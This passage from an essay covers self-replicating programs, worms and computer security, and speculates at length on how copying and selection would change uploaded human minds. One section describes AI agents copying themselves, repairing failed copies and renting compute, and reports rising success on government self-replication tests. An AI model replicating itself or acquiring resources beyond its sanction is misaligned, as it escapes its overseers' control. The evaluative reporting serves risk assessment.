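Ray's team started with an organism that had ten "cells", which were simulated processors running different parts of the same code. Two cells each copied half of the code. The other eight each collected data about a different machine, including its speed and how crowded it was. The organism compared the results and sent its offspring to the machine with the most speed per cell already there.

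In the early runs, the organisms lost their sensory cells. *Non-functional Sensory System* (Ray, 1998) describes one with 256 cells, the most the system allowed, all of which worked on copying. Its code had grown from 320 bytes to 4,352, although it used only 125 of those bytes. After reproducing, it moved to a machine more or less at random.

The team then found that errors in its own software had left the organisms blind to about 90% of the network, so their sensory cells had been using processing time without providing much useful information. The programmers fixed the errors at the end of October 1997 and began a new run a few days later. *Functional Sensory System* (Ray, 1998) reports that the organisms in this run kept their sensory cells indefinitely and evolved many different ways of choosing a machine. On several occasions, an organism's descendants carried two copies of a gene,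 one used by the copying cells and one by the sensory cells, and the copies gradually became different. Biologists believe that complex organisms gained many of their genes this way.

Blakeslee's newspaper report on the new run, *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*, says it was too early to know whether complexity would increase hugely. Ray had hoped for something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. He had also set a more modest test of whether organisms with two types of cell would evolve a third. Ray's later summary, *Evolution of Complexity*, reports that they did, when the sensory cells split into two groups with different tasks. This fell far short of an explosion in complexity, which the project never produced.

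The accidental comparison between the two sets of runs still suggests that self-copying programs can keep an ability that uses processing time, provided it helps them find more. It doesn't show that they could take processing time from anyone who wanted to use it. The organisms ran only on processing time the owners weren't using, and an owner could suspend all of them on a machine with one keystroke. An upload that paid for its hardware would be in the same position as those owners.

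### Bigger predictions

Dibbell expected self-copying programs to roam freely, well beyond a reserve. He thought the world's computers would merge into one vast decentralised machine, which people would need such programs to manage. He also thought a wild ecology of programs might arise unplanned, because virus writers would keep writing viruses. Companies including AT&T, Apple and Sony were then backing Telescript, a language for software agents that would travel between computers to buy and trade for their users. Telescript failed commercially. Today the program usually stays on its owner's machines, and users send it requests.

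The historian George Dyson (2012) thinks self-copying code did take over, if the term is defined broadly enough. In *A Universe of Self-Replicating Code*, he includes software that people copy because they find it useful, and he calls the relationship symbiotic. An upload could spread in the same way if people wanted its work. In 2005, Dyson visited the Princeton basement where engineers had begun to build the computer that Barricelli later used for his experiments. It had become a server room, where one powerful machine was used only to monitor incoming data and try to keep out unwanted self-replicating code.

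*Could the digital world eventually compete with the biological world?* (2016), a Macquarie University announcement, describes a paper in which the biologist Michael Gillings and colleagues treat the internet as an organism that can evolve. They predicted that in about a hundred years it would hold more information than all the DNA on Earth. Because new forms of life have often driven older ones to extinction, they thought people should work to avoid the same fate. They also warned that any symbiosis can become parasitic, and that direct connections between brains and the internet might let a digital organism attack people's minds.

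The quantity of information is a poor measure of this danger because it includes files that don't copy themselves, such as a film stored on a million phones. The forecast also assumes that the internet keeps growing by 30% to 40% a year. At 35%, it would grow about ten-trillion-fold in a century, and people would have to build and power all that storage. Gillings argues more convincingly that people already depend on computers to run trains, planes and power grids. A worm that shut these down could do great harm without evolving.

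### What keeps a worm from growing without limit

A worm's population grows only if each copy infects more than one other machine, on average, before someone removes it. A simple formula gives this number:

R = v × T/t

Here t is the time a copy takes to infect another machine when every machine with the relevant flaw is still open to infection, v is the fraction of those machines that are still unpatched and uninfected, and T is the time before the owner removes the copy. If t is one minute and T is ten hours, each copy infects 600 machines at first, when v is 1. Patching half the machines only reduces this to 300. To stop the worm, owners would have to patch more than 599 machines in every 600, or remove each copy within a minute. Cleaning up is far too slow against a worm like Slammer, so defenders try to prevent infections.

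Permissions help limit the spread of self-replicating programs. An operating system lets each program change only certain files, and the processor helps keep programs out of one another's memory. In the Tierra simulation, parasites could use their hosts' code freely, but on an ordinary machine a worm needs a flaw or a user's mistake to get that kind of access.

Spafford gives some evidence that such restrictions matter. Viruses flourished on the personal computers of the early 1990s, whose designers had assumed a single trusted user and provided almost no protection. The only viruses he knew of on mainframes, large machines shared by many users, were researchers' experiments. He thought the restrictions on mainframes were part of the reason, but mainframe users were also more expert and used their machines differently. A modern data centre is more like a mainframe than like those personal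 computers, and uploads would need something at least as large. But many data centres now run the same operating system as small servers, so one flaw can affect both.

Isolation limits the damage when a program gets in. Data centres usually run customers' software in virtual machines, which share hardware but normally can't access one another. Ray's organisms ran behind a similar barrier. Firewalls block unexpected traffic between machines, and the most sensitive computers may have no outside connection.

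Differences between systems also limit the spread of self-replicating programs, as they did with Slammer. Spafford compares viruses to species with narrow niches, because a virus written for one type of machine will not survive on another.

The owner of the hardware can also switch a machine off or wipe it. In the 1990s, stealing processing time cost the owner little, because most computers used the same power whether or not they were doing anything. Modern processors use much less when idle, and cloud companies charge customers by the hour or second, so stolen processing time can now raise the owner's bills. Owners sometimes discover from a higher bill that criminals are secretly mining cryptocurrency on their servers.

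An upload's most important protection may be a contract with a data centre, which can reserve particular processors and memory for one customer. A program with no account gets none of these resources, however fast it copies itself elsewhere. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, the coefficient for the harm small programs do to uploads would then be close to zero. The upload would not need to compete for free processor time, but it would need money and a host that honoured the contract.

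### When the defences fail

Fred Cohen, who formally defined computer viruses in 1983, and others proved that no program can identify every virus without making mistakes. Spafford notes that it is easy to write a scanner that never misses a virus, because it can report every program as infected. But a useful scanner has to miss some viruses to avoid too many false alarms.

Old infections also persist. Spafford predicted that viruses would remain a problem for many years even if nobody wrote another one. According to Dibbell, the Den Zuk virus was still copying itself six years after it left the island of Java, although the antivirus industry was spending tens of millions of dollars a year.

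Patches work only if people install them. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. Security software can also cause failures. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines in a few hours without any attack. The machines failed together because they all ran the same product, which had deep access to the operating system.

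Uploads could be especially vulnerable to such failures because a few companies might run all of them, using the same emulation software on the same type of hardware. A worm that gained control of a host's management system could stop every upload there without competing with any of them for processing time. Different hosts could use different software, but writing and testing a second emulator would be expensive. Offline backups would be cheaper and would let a lineage survive the loss of all its running copies, though the restored uploads would remember nothing after the last backup.

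### Stealing or altering an upload

A thief who copied an upload would leave the original running, so the theft might go unnoticed. The upload's size gives some protection, because a security team could spot an unexpected transfer that lasted most of a day, but an employee could carry the same data out of the building on a few hard disks. The thief would then need a machine that could run an upload, which at first would probably limit the crime to governments and large companies.

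The stolen copy would remember everything the original knew, including its secrets. Its new owner could put it to work or question it. If it refused, the owner could restore it to its earlier state and try again, and it would not remember refusing. Theft might still greatly increase an upload's fitness, if fitness is measured by the number of copies.

Someone could also alter an upload in place. One defence Spafford describes is an integrity checker, which calculates a number from each file and raises an alarm if the number later changes. This works well for files that should stay the same, but an upload's synapses would change whenever it learned something, and the checker would raise the same alarm for learning as for tampering. It could still protect the emulation software and any parts of the brain model meant to stay fixed. Encryption can protect a stored upload, but a host normally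 has to decrypt the upload to run it. Some processors are designed to hide a customer's data even from the owner of the machine, though researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in them.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg argue that much of the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processing time, but uploads are more likely to destabilise relations between countries if processing time is easy to steal. They tentatively think the computers could be kept secure, and in that case they favour developing the technology openly. They were mainly concerned with the danger to humanity, but uploads would have just as much reason to want secure computers.

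### AI agents that copy themselves

A self-replicating program that could plan would not have to be compact or evolve blindly. An AI agent uses a model, usually a language model, to work through a task in many steps. If a copy failed to run, the agent could look for the reason and change its own code. Spafford saw the programmer as the only source of change, but here the program would fill that role itself. A large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes or more and needs powerful processors, so it might run on the same clusters as uploads. The agent might even earn money to rent those clusters, and uploads would then have to outbid it.

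The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that AI models' success rates in its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The tests covered separate parts of the process, such as obtaining computing power, under simplified conditions. The institute thought models at that time were unlikely to replicate themselves in the real world. Models have improved considerably since then, so its judgement may be out of date.

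## How would life in a network change a human mind?

Life in a network could change uploaded minds in three ways. First, an upload could change without any change to its design, because people act differently in different surroundings. A restless bookkeeper who grows calmer in a quiet office may become restless again elsewhere. Second, a population of uploads could change while each member stayed the same, if some left more copies than others. If employers copy only calm bookkeepers, restless ones become rare. Third, an upload could replace parts of itself with other software. If the bookkeeper installs a program that suppresses restlessness, the feeling may never return unless someone kept a backup. These processes work at different speeds and put different things at risk, though writers on uploads often conflate them.

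### The same person somewhere else

Psychologists have argued for decades about how far behaviour depends on personality and how far on the situation. In 1968 Walter Mischel pointed out that scores on personality questionnaires seldom correlated with what people did at above about 0.30, where 0 means the scores don't help to predict behaviour and 1 means they predict it perfectly. Other critics later raised the limit to 0.40. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, gives these low figures as the basis for the claim that personality traits don't matter.

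Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, replies that situations often predict behavior no better than personality does. Some of the best-known experiments on the power of situations found effects of about the same size. With a correlation between 0.30 and 0.40, predictions of which of two ways a person will act are right 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Funder thinks it is a mistake to assume that the more the person matters, the less the situation does.

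Researchers can separate the two by studying the same people in the same situations. Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, explains the method with made-up anxiety scores for three people giving a speech, going on a first date and attending a funeral. One of them averages 6.7 across the three situations. The average score at the funeral is 7.3, and the average of all the scores is 5.9. If her anxiety depended only on how anxious she usually is and how upsetting funerals usually are, she would score 6.7 + 7.3 − 5.9 = 8.1. She actually scores 9, and the extra 0.9 comes from the combination of this person with this situation.

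The table shows how much of the variation in several studies came from each source. The rest came from measurement error or something the researchers didn't record.

| What researchers measured | Person | Situation | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety in situations described on a questionnaire | 8% | 7% | 17% |
| Anxiety with different members of a therapy group | 15% | 3% | 37% |
| Five main personality traits, Dutch and Italian students | about 12% | about 12% | about 12% |
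| The same traits in another study of Dutch students | about 20% | about 12% | about 20% |
| Scores in a video game with different partners | 63% | none | 35% |

The combinations in the last column suggest that the same situation would affect people differently, so a few trials probably wouldn't show how uploads in general respond to life in a network. The same virtual office might steady one person's upload and unnerve another's, so an employer would learn little about one upload from a successful trial with another. Copies of a single upload would at least start with the same responses.

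People also vary a lot from hour to hour. Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, collected 72,211 reports from 1,596 German-speaking adults, who described their current state and surroundings several times a day. Differences between moments in the same person's life accounted for 42% to 52% of the variation in the five traits, compared with two thirds or more in earlier studies. Some patterns reversed depending on what people were doing. When they were working, people tended to feel more conscientious if they had a stronger sense that work needed doing, but when they were relaxing, they tended to feel less conscientious.

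People remain recognisable despite all this variation. Funder cites an analysis in which people's average tendencies were very stable, with a correlation of about 0.80, while their patterns of response to particular situations were much less stable, at about 0.30. But everyone in these studies had a body, needed sleep and lived among other humans. The evidence makes it very likely that an upload would behave differently in a network, but we can't infer from it how differently, because no psychologist has studied a situation that strange.

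An upload's behaviour could also change a lot while its character stayed the same. *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model*, a psychology article, describes "strong" situations, in which norms or rituals leave so little freedom that nearly everyone acts alike. An upload whose owner inspected every sentence it wrote would be in a strong situation. Uploads with different characters might all seem meek under such inspection, and their differences might show again once it stopped.

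Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, writes that an upload with no connection to the world would probably go crazy or attempt suicide. He expects the same of early emulations that get important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion. But he thinks even very crude fingers and eyes or ears might make an upload's life worth living, and that it could then earn money by writing novels or doing mathematics.

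Moravec (1992) writes in *Pigs in Cyberspace* that a mind without senses, like a television tuned to an empty channel, turns up the amplification in search of a signal and begins to find patterns in the noise. He says that people floating in sensory deprivation tanks start to hallucinate after twelve hours, but he cites no study, and people probably differ in how soon this happens. He concludes that a human mind could do without a physical body but would almost always need the illusion of having one.

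This illusion could take up far more storage than the mind. Moravec estimates that a brain would need less than 10<sup>15</sup> bits (close to the 100 terabytes of the example upload), and that a body and its immediate surroundings would need a thousand times as much. Uploads could share some of the surroundings.

An upload's speed would also affect how it experienced the world. Hanson imagines uploads that think about 260 times as fast as humans. To them, a message would seem to take 260 times as long to arrive, and an interest rate of 5% a year would feel like about 0.02%. A careful saver might no longer see much point in saving. At this speed, an upload would experience a thousand years in less than four calendar years. Hanson suggests that after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, uploads might go crazy in some unknown way or gradually lose the ability to learn. Owners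 might then prefer to restart from a backup made when the upload was younger.

Restoring an upload from a backup can undo what a bad environment has done to its mind, but the upload also loses everything else it has learned since the backup was made. If the owner instead copies an upload that has changed, for example by becoming bitter, every copy starts with the same change, and the owner could make a million copies.

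### Who gets copied?

Hanson also argues in his article that uploading would restart the evolution of human values. He assumes that engineers learn to copy a brain before they can write a program with the same abilities, so uploads do work that no other software can do. AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, so this order of events now looks unlikely. Hanson notes that many of his conclusions might no longer apply once human-level AI became affordable.

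His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She will keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy will have to start from scratch. She might agree if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. If lawyers' wages are well above that level, she might agree even if the copy has to borrow the money for its own hardware.

The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so the wage falls until it reaches the lowest income at which she would agree to another. Even if most lawyers refused to copy themselves, a few willing ones would be enough to bring the wage close to the lowest that any of those few would accept. Many of the others would lose their jobs, and a large fraction of the lawyers still working would be copies of one person.

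Human populations have not behaved like this in recent centuries. Hanson thinks this is because humans reproduce slowly and economies have lately grown faster than populations, so average incomes have risen. He also thinks the world has been changing too fast for human values to evolve quickly enough to keep up. Uploads could multiply much faster and would pass on all their values to each copy, so evolution could keep up again.

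Life in a network would favour capable people who were willing to copy themselves and who valued life even when it was hard. This would not require mutation at first, because some people are already like this and would become the majority. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) similarly thinks that even if every copy were perfect, at least some people alive today would upload, make many copies of themselves and happily give up leisure if it helped them multiply.

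Hanson expects that once the descendants of such people had taken over, further evolution would depend on how far values can shift with age or in extreme circumstances. Lenders could speed this up by seeking uploads with the most extreme and adaptable values, since these would be the most likely to repay a loan. Someone might also try torture or the equivalent of drugs on an upload, restarting it from the same saved state for each new attempt. Hanson thinks someone would probably do such experiments if they worked, though he doesn't advocate them.

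### How fast a trait would spread

Even a small advantage in copying can transform a population. Let p<sub>0</sub> be the share of uploads that have some trait at the start and p<sub>t</sub> their share after t generations. Suppose that uploads with the trait leave 1 + s copies for every one that the others leave. In each generation, the ratio of those with the trait to those without it is then multiplied by 1 + s:

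p<sub>t</sub>/(1 − p<sub>t</sub>) = p<sub>0</sub>/(1 − p<sub>0</sub>) × (1 + s)<sup>t</sup>

Suppose that 1% of uploads are unusually willing to work for low pay, and that they leave 5% more copies per generation than the rest. There is one of them for every 99 others at the start. They make up half the population when there is one for every one, so 1.05<sup>t</sup> has to equal 99:

t = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94 generations

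After another 94 generations, they would make up 99% of the population. A trait that started in one upload in a million would spread to half the population in about 283 generations.

How long this takes depends on the length of a generation. If new copies replaced old ones once a year, 94 generations would take 94 years. If they replaced them every 22 hours, the time needed to send one copy of the example upload, 94 generations would take about 12 weeks. The same number of human generations would take more than 2,300 years.

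The formula assumes that the advantage stays at 5% however common the trait becomes, but it would often change. If restless bookkeepers were better at noticing fraud, firms would pay more for them as they became scarce, and the population might settle at a mixture of restless bookkeepers and others. Hanson makes a similar point when he says that copies of one person might do badly in creative trades because they think too much alike.

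The trait also has to affect who gets copied. If a job were so tightly controlled that calm and restless bookkeepers produced identical work, an employer who judged them by their work would have no reason to copy one rather than the other, and selection would not make restlessness more or less common.

### What selection would favour

Hanson expects the lineages that get the greatest return on everything they pay for, including new copies, new skills and leisure, to win in the long run. Uploads that made copies simply because they liked having more of them would be numerous for a while, but many of the copies would earn too little, and the lineage would end up with less wealth and fewer members. Uploads that were too reluctant to copy themselves would also lose ground. The winning lineages would give up "frills" that did not make them more productive, but they would not become as poor as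 possible.

Attitudes to death would probably change as well. A risky venture might require making a copy that would most likely run out of money and lose its hardware. Many people would see this as sending someone to die. Others might compare it to a party they were too drunk to remember, because only the experiences since the last copy would be lost. Hanson expects evolution to favor uploads with the second attitude, because they could take on more of the ventures that pay off.

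He thinks the desire for children might be the hardest value to change. Early uploading technology probably couldn't create a baby's brain or model how a child's brain develops. Even if it could, a lineage that spent money on raising children would usually grow more slowly than one that copied adults, who could work at once. An upload could keep wanting a child long after that desire had stopped leading uploads to have children.

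People who didn't want this life would not necessarily die out. In *Racing toward the spike* (Broderick, 2004), Hanson says that an upload who limited its copying might turn a small initial sum into "fabulous wealth", even while the typical copy lived near subsistence. Bostrom describes two ways such people could lose. Their rivals might gradually take their resources until they died out. Or they might go on living comfortably, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and the world's wealth shrank towards nothing. He doubts that they could protect their property for ever. Even if they did, he would consider the outcome a disaster, because the rest of the universe's resources would go to beings with less worthwhile lives.

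Selection among unedited uploads is a choice between whole people. An employer who copies a lawyer for her stamina also copies her sense of humour and her love for her sister. The most common uploads might be copies of very unusual people, but they would still resemble people who had existed, apart from any changes caused by living as uploads. Someone would have to edit parts of an upload to produce a mind unlike any human's.

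### Buying a new mind piece by piece

Moravec describes how uploads might alter their own minds. He imagines a network in which uploads and AI programs make a living by trading. They sell discoveries, advice or art, buy memory and processing time, and eventually disappear if they can't cover their costs. The AIs work on data directly, but an upload might have to see another program as an animal or a demon, and entries in an account book as coins. A computer would have to turn the data into a scene, and the emulated brain would then have to turn the scene back into ideas. Moravec compares the upload to a person in a deep diving suit "plodding along among a troupe of acrobatic dolphins".

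To save money, uploads would begin by removing the simulated body and the parts of the brain that interpret its senses. A simpler program would produce roughly the same experiences, computing only the details the upload noticed. Uploads would still think in terms of places, colours and faces, which are poor tools for most kinds of data, so the AIs would still have an advantage. Some uploads might therefore buy programs from the AIs to replace more and more of their innermost mental processes. Moravec expects the resulting mind to have wonderful clarity and breadth, but he does not think anyone could still call it human.

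By his own estimate, nearly all the storage is saved in the first step, when the upload drops its simulated body and surroundings. If these take up a thousand times as much storage as the brain, removing them saves 99.9% of the total, and the upload might hardly notice. Replacing the whole brain could save no more than the remaining 0.1%. Processing time might be divided differently, but an upload that had already dropped its body would probably need a stronger reason than storage to replace its own thinking with new programs. The most likely reason is that the new programs would do better work.

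In 1992 Moravec wrote that a few humans might find a niche selling "human-flavored art", while others might feel a strong incentive to change. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), he made almost the same argument but wrote that most would be "compelled" to change. The strength of the pressure would depend on how much the AIs charged for their work, and on whether an upload had savings or customers who wanted a human.

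Moravec is more hopeful about character in the later essay. He expects former humans who have left Earth and rebuilt themselves to "remain humanly decent", because a bad reputation would do great harm to beings who live for ages and can remember billions of others. He suggests that they might rarely alter a constitution of basic principles while freely redesigning everything else. Those with better principles would become more numerous, so selection would act on the constitutions too. Under this arrangement, decency would last as long as it was advantageous, even in a mind that had lost all trace of its original body.

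### The mindless outsourcers

Bostrom took the replacement of parts further in a scenario he calls "The Mindless Outsourcers". Engineers learn to isolate the faculties of an uploaded mind and connect them to faculties from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so the standards spread. Uploads begin to see no reason to know arithmetic when they can rent it to do their accounts, and later no reason to find their own words or run their own personal lives. Some still prefer to do these things themselves, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and eventually lose to their competitors.

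The final loss in this scenario is consciousness. Bostrom worries that a large collection of specialised modules might have no more experience of its own than a company or a state, which most people do not consider conscious apart from its members. His concern is with this modular structure, not with minds running on silicon. Such a society might be richer and cleverer than ours but have nobody in it who could enjoy the wealth.

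All this requires that a mind can be divided into independent modules, which Bostrom concedes might not be possible. The modules for mathematics, language and decision-making may have to fit one another. In that case, a bundle of modules with roughly the abilities of a human mind would be the most efficient arrangement. But he sees no good reason to be confident of this, because human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons.

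Renting a faculty would also have drawbacks. Bostrom points to the economics of the firm, which goes back to Ronald Coase's work in the 1930s on why companies do some jobs themselves instead of buying everything in. Finding a supplier and agreeing on terms takes time and money. An upload that rented its decision-making would have to reveal its goals to the supplier, and it would need some judgement of its own to tell whether the decisions were good. These drawbacks would most discourage uploads from giving up their own judgement and goals, which matter more to a person's character than arithmetic does.

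People already leave arithmetic to calculators without losing much that they care about. But a living brain saves little by giving up a skill it no longer uses, whereas an upload uses computing power for every neuron it runs. An upload that rented a skill would therefore have a reason to delete its own version, and it couldn't easily reverse that decision.

### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the uploads remain conscious but have stopped doing the things that make life worthwhile. Humour, love, games, art and friendship helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, or at least came from dispositions that did. In a network, the most successful uploads might be those that worked constantly at something dull, to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Even without modules, selection among whole people could push in this direction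 if those who cared least about friends and games left the most copies.

Hanson's forecast is milder, because he expects uploads to keep any leisure that makes them more productive. How much they would keep depends on why people need leisure. Humans soon work badly without rest, but an owner could save an upload when it was rested and cheerful, start a copy from that file for each day's work, and delete the copy in the evening. Every copy would remember a good holiday from before the save, but none would take a new one. Uploads would keep more leisure in jobs where they had to build on what they had learned the day before, because the owner could not keep going back to the same file.

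Bostrom doubts that play would survive among uploads as a way to impress others. Many biologists explain the peacock's tail as a signal that is hard to fake, since only a healthy bird can sustain one, and art or wit might work in a similar way. But many such displays in nature evolved to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. An upload that wanted to prove its abilities could let an auditor inspect its mind directly, which might take much less effort than writing poetry. A display can also use a lot of resources without being worth preserving. Bostrom's example is the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, in which chiefs competed by publicly destroying their wealth.

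Bostrom presents both scenarios as possibilities, to weaken the belief that evolution naturally leads towards what people value. He argues that if evolution leads elsewhere by default, only a singleton could control it. He also points out that behaviour could change before any selection took place. If communities of uploads foresaw that they would lose to harder-working rivals, they might give up their pleasures in advance. Everyone could then change within a single generation because of a forecast that might be wrong.

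### Do people stay human only because they have to?

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala argues that humans occupy a small region in the space of possible minds and that various constraints keep them there. People can't merge their brains, rewrite their desires, hand over all their thinking to outside programs or copy their best workers. Cultures all over the world have jokes, gossip, music and mourning, which have lasted while these constraints have held.

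Technology gradually loosens the constraints on human minds. Somebody will take advantage of each new freedom, and may eventually outcompete those who refuse. Sotala expects minds to change in the way that Spiegelman's RNA did when it no longer had to infect anything. He thinks a mind that lost only one constraint might still be recognisable as having once been human, but one that lost enough of them would not. He doubts that any attempt to prevent this will work.

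Minds can change more when fewer things constrain them, but they won't necessarily change in any particular direction. Two examples lead to opposite results. In one, people learn to edit their desires. Someone having a bad day raises their mood a little, finds that the new mood makes a further increase attractive, and ends up perfectly satisfied and doing almost nothing. In the other, owners copy only the best workers, and the population fills with minds that never stop working. An upload with a generous trust fund could stay satisfied and idle for centuries, but one that had to earn its processing time each day would soon lose its hardware if it tried.

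Animals that lose a constraint also adapt to whatever replaces it. Sotala mentions that fish in dark caves lose their sight. Mexican cavefish lost their eyes once sight stopped being useful. They also evolved more taste buds and more of the sense organs that detect movement in water, because finding food in the dark had become more important.

Unused abilities decay in animals partly because random mutations damage them and selection no longer removes the damaged versions. Uploads would have much less of this problem, since computers copy files almost exactly. A love of music that took no noticeable processing time could last through thousands of copies even if no customer paid for it. Selection would remove it only if it used up a scarce resource, or if the uploads who had it happened to be worse at paid work.

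If wages fell as far as Hanson predicts, a typical upload would also have less to spare than most people in rich countries have now, and it would have to justify every hour of processing. A reader commenting on Sotala's essay objected that human development had so far eased such constraints. Bostrom suggests this might not continue, because incomes have risen as a result of people having children slowly and having fewer than they could support. Uploads could remove both limits by copying themselves. The poverty that would press them to shed their human traits would therefore come largely from their own copying.

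What uploads shed would then depend on what their customers wanted. Someone who paid an upload for legal advice might not care whether it had friends, but someone who paid for company probably would. Even then, an upload that felt real affection would have an advantage only if it was more convincing or cheaper to run than a program that imitated affection.

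## What could keep an uploaded mind human?

An upload might keep its human character even if its customers didn't value that character. It might have an exact copy in storage, or a brain that no engineer knew how to alter. It might live in surroundings that encouraged human habits, or want to stay as it was. Governments or groups of uploads could also make rules to protect human character, and competition might reward some human traits.

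### Exact copies and stored originals

Random copying errors are the easiest threat to prevent. Bostrom suggests checking each copy of an upload against the original several times before running it. A 256-bit checksum would miss a randomly damaged copy only about once in 10<sup>77</sup> cases.

Storing originals would also be cheap. A 100-terabyte upload would fit on a handful of large hard disks costing a few thousand dollars, while running it would cost about $15 million a year even on the lowest estimate. Suppose five archives each held a copy, had a 1% chance of losing it in any year, and replaced lost copies from one another. The chance of all five losing their copies in the same year would be one in ten billion if the archives failed independently, which they might not if they all used the same software.

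But exact copying doesn't stop selection. If one lineage leaves 105 copies in the time another leaves 100, exact copying preserves whatever caused the difference. Bostrom argues that people already inclined to multiply at any cost would have to disappear from the population, and he sees no practical and ethical way to make that happen.

New kinds of upload would also appear without copying errors. Bostrom points out that learning, growing older, adding new abilities or combining modules from different minds could have effects that nobody predicted. To prevent these effects, a society might have to ban experiments, enhancements and social change, and he thinks such a static world would be undesirable in itself.

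A stored original would be safe from all this, but someone would have to start it. If they waited fifty years, the upload might find its skills out of date and a cheaper program doing its job. Someone would also need to have maintained an emulator that could still read the file.

Bostrom suggests a more active use for a saved copy. Before altering itself, an upload could make a copy to act as overseer, with the authority to reverse the alteration within a set time if it judged the change to be for the worse. This might work well for a large and sudden change, but less well for a long series of small ones. If the upload made a new overseer before each change, each later overseer would be a copy of a mind that had already changed. If it kept the first overseer forever, a mind from decades earlier could still veto its changes. Running overseers would also use processing time, while less careful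 uploads could use theirs to run more copies of themselves.

### Brains that nobody can redesign

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that people will learn to emulate brains before they understand them well enough to separate their functions. Engineers might make a few modest adjustments, but they couldn't remove grief or join one person's memory to another's judgement. Hanson therefore expects uploads to remain recognisably human even under intense competition.

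Evolved systems are often hard to edit because one part does several jobs. One program that evolved in Avida to perform the EQU function needed 35 instructions to do so, and 22 of them were also used for simpler functions. Human emotions also seem to have more than one use. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, can score normally on intelligence tests but make disastrous decisions about money and relationships. The neurologist Antonio Damasio attributed this to the loss of emotional signals that normally guide choices. An owner who removed an upload's emotions to save processing time might therefore make it worse at its work.

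But an owner wouldn't need to understand a brain to improve it by trial and error. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes experiments on thousands or millions of copies of one upload. Some experiments would try different ways of teaching the copies. Others would alter the software to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but some might make them more productive. The experimenters would keep the more productive copies and delete the rest.

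Such experiments could pay for themselves even if they nearly always failed. Suppose only one alteration in 10,000 reduces the processing an upload needs by 1%, and each takes a day to test. At $1,700 an hour, 10,000 tests cost about $408 million. Running 65,536 uploads at $15 million each costs about $980 billion a year, so a saving of 1% is worth nearly $10 billion a year. But the owner would learn little from a day of testing at work about whether the altered upload still loved its family, and could destroy that affection without knowing it.

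Uploading would also make brains easier to understand. Researchers can't record every neuron in a living human brain, but they could record every simulated neuron in an emulation. They could also rerun the same moment many times, changing one connection each time. Hanson thinks the age he describes might last only a year or two of calendar time, although fast uploads would experience it as much longer. His assumption that brains are opaque might not hold for long after that.

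### A body and a house

An upload with simulated hands, regular meals and a front door would have more reason to keep behaving like a human. As Kurzweil argued, software could supply these things. They could also help an upload do its job, if uploads without them became confused or unhappy.

The computing needed to simulate an upload's surroundings depends on how detailed they must be. Moravec thought that a body and its immediate surroundings would take a thousand times as much storage as the brain, but a program need not compute details that nobody is looking at. A high-end graphics card can draw a convincing landscape with about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, a ten-thousandth of the lowest estimate for running an upload. Touch, taste and a realistic body would need more. Even if they took a hundred times as much computing as the landscape, they would add only about 1% to the computing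 needed for the upload itself.

Familiar surroundings wouldn't necessarily preserve an uploaded mind. An upload could keep a house because visitors expected one, yet spend all its time in the office. It could also replace its own feelings with rented software while leaving the house unchanged. And a rival without a house would have 1% more to spend on copies.

### What it costs to have values

Uploads that care about music or friendship could compete as hard as uploads that care only about copying themselves. They could work as long, save as much, and spend their savings on music and friends later. Selection would then favour patience, which both kind and selfish minds can have. In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a general version of this idea, called the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption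 is that an agent with good values can do whatever its ruthless rivals do, and differ only in how it finally uses the resources it gains.

The assumption looks most plausible in space. Suppose two civilisations send out self-copying spacecraft at the same time. One wants to fill the universe with happy people, and the other only wants to spread. The first has to store extra instructions in each craft, which might slow its craft down by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light years, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind, and luck would make a much bigger difference. The race would also end, because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies out of reach. The first civilisation could then use its share for happy lives.

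In a network, having values might reduce the number of copies a lineage leaves in every generation. If it leaves a fraction c fewer copies per generation than a rival, its size relative to the rival after t generations is (1 − c)<sup>t</sup> of what it was at the start. The table shows this fraction.

| Cost of keeping human character | After 100 generations | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
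| 1% fewer copies in every generation | 37% | 0.004% | almost nothing |
| 0.1% fewer in every generation | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| One in a million fewer in every generation | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 1% fewer, once only | 99% | 99% | 99% |

At 22 hours per generation, 1,000 generations take about two and a half years and 10,000 take about 25 years. A 1% disadvantage from running a simulated house would therefore ruin a lineage that had to keep pace with its rivals, even though an individual might not notice it.

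A spacecraft can keep an unused goal in memory using almost no resources. A human love of music is harder to set aside, because the neurons involved also do other things and the emulation has to keep computing them. An upload that avoided its friends for 25 years to work might no longer want to see them afterwards. In a network, the work may also never end, because processors wear out and uploads have to keep buying new ones.

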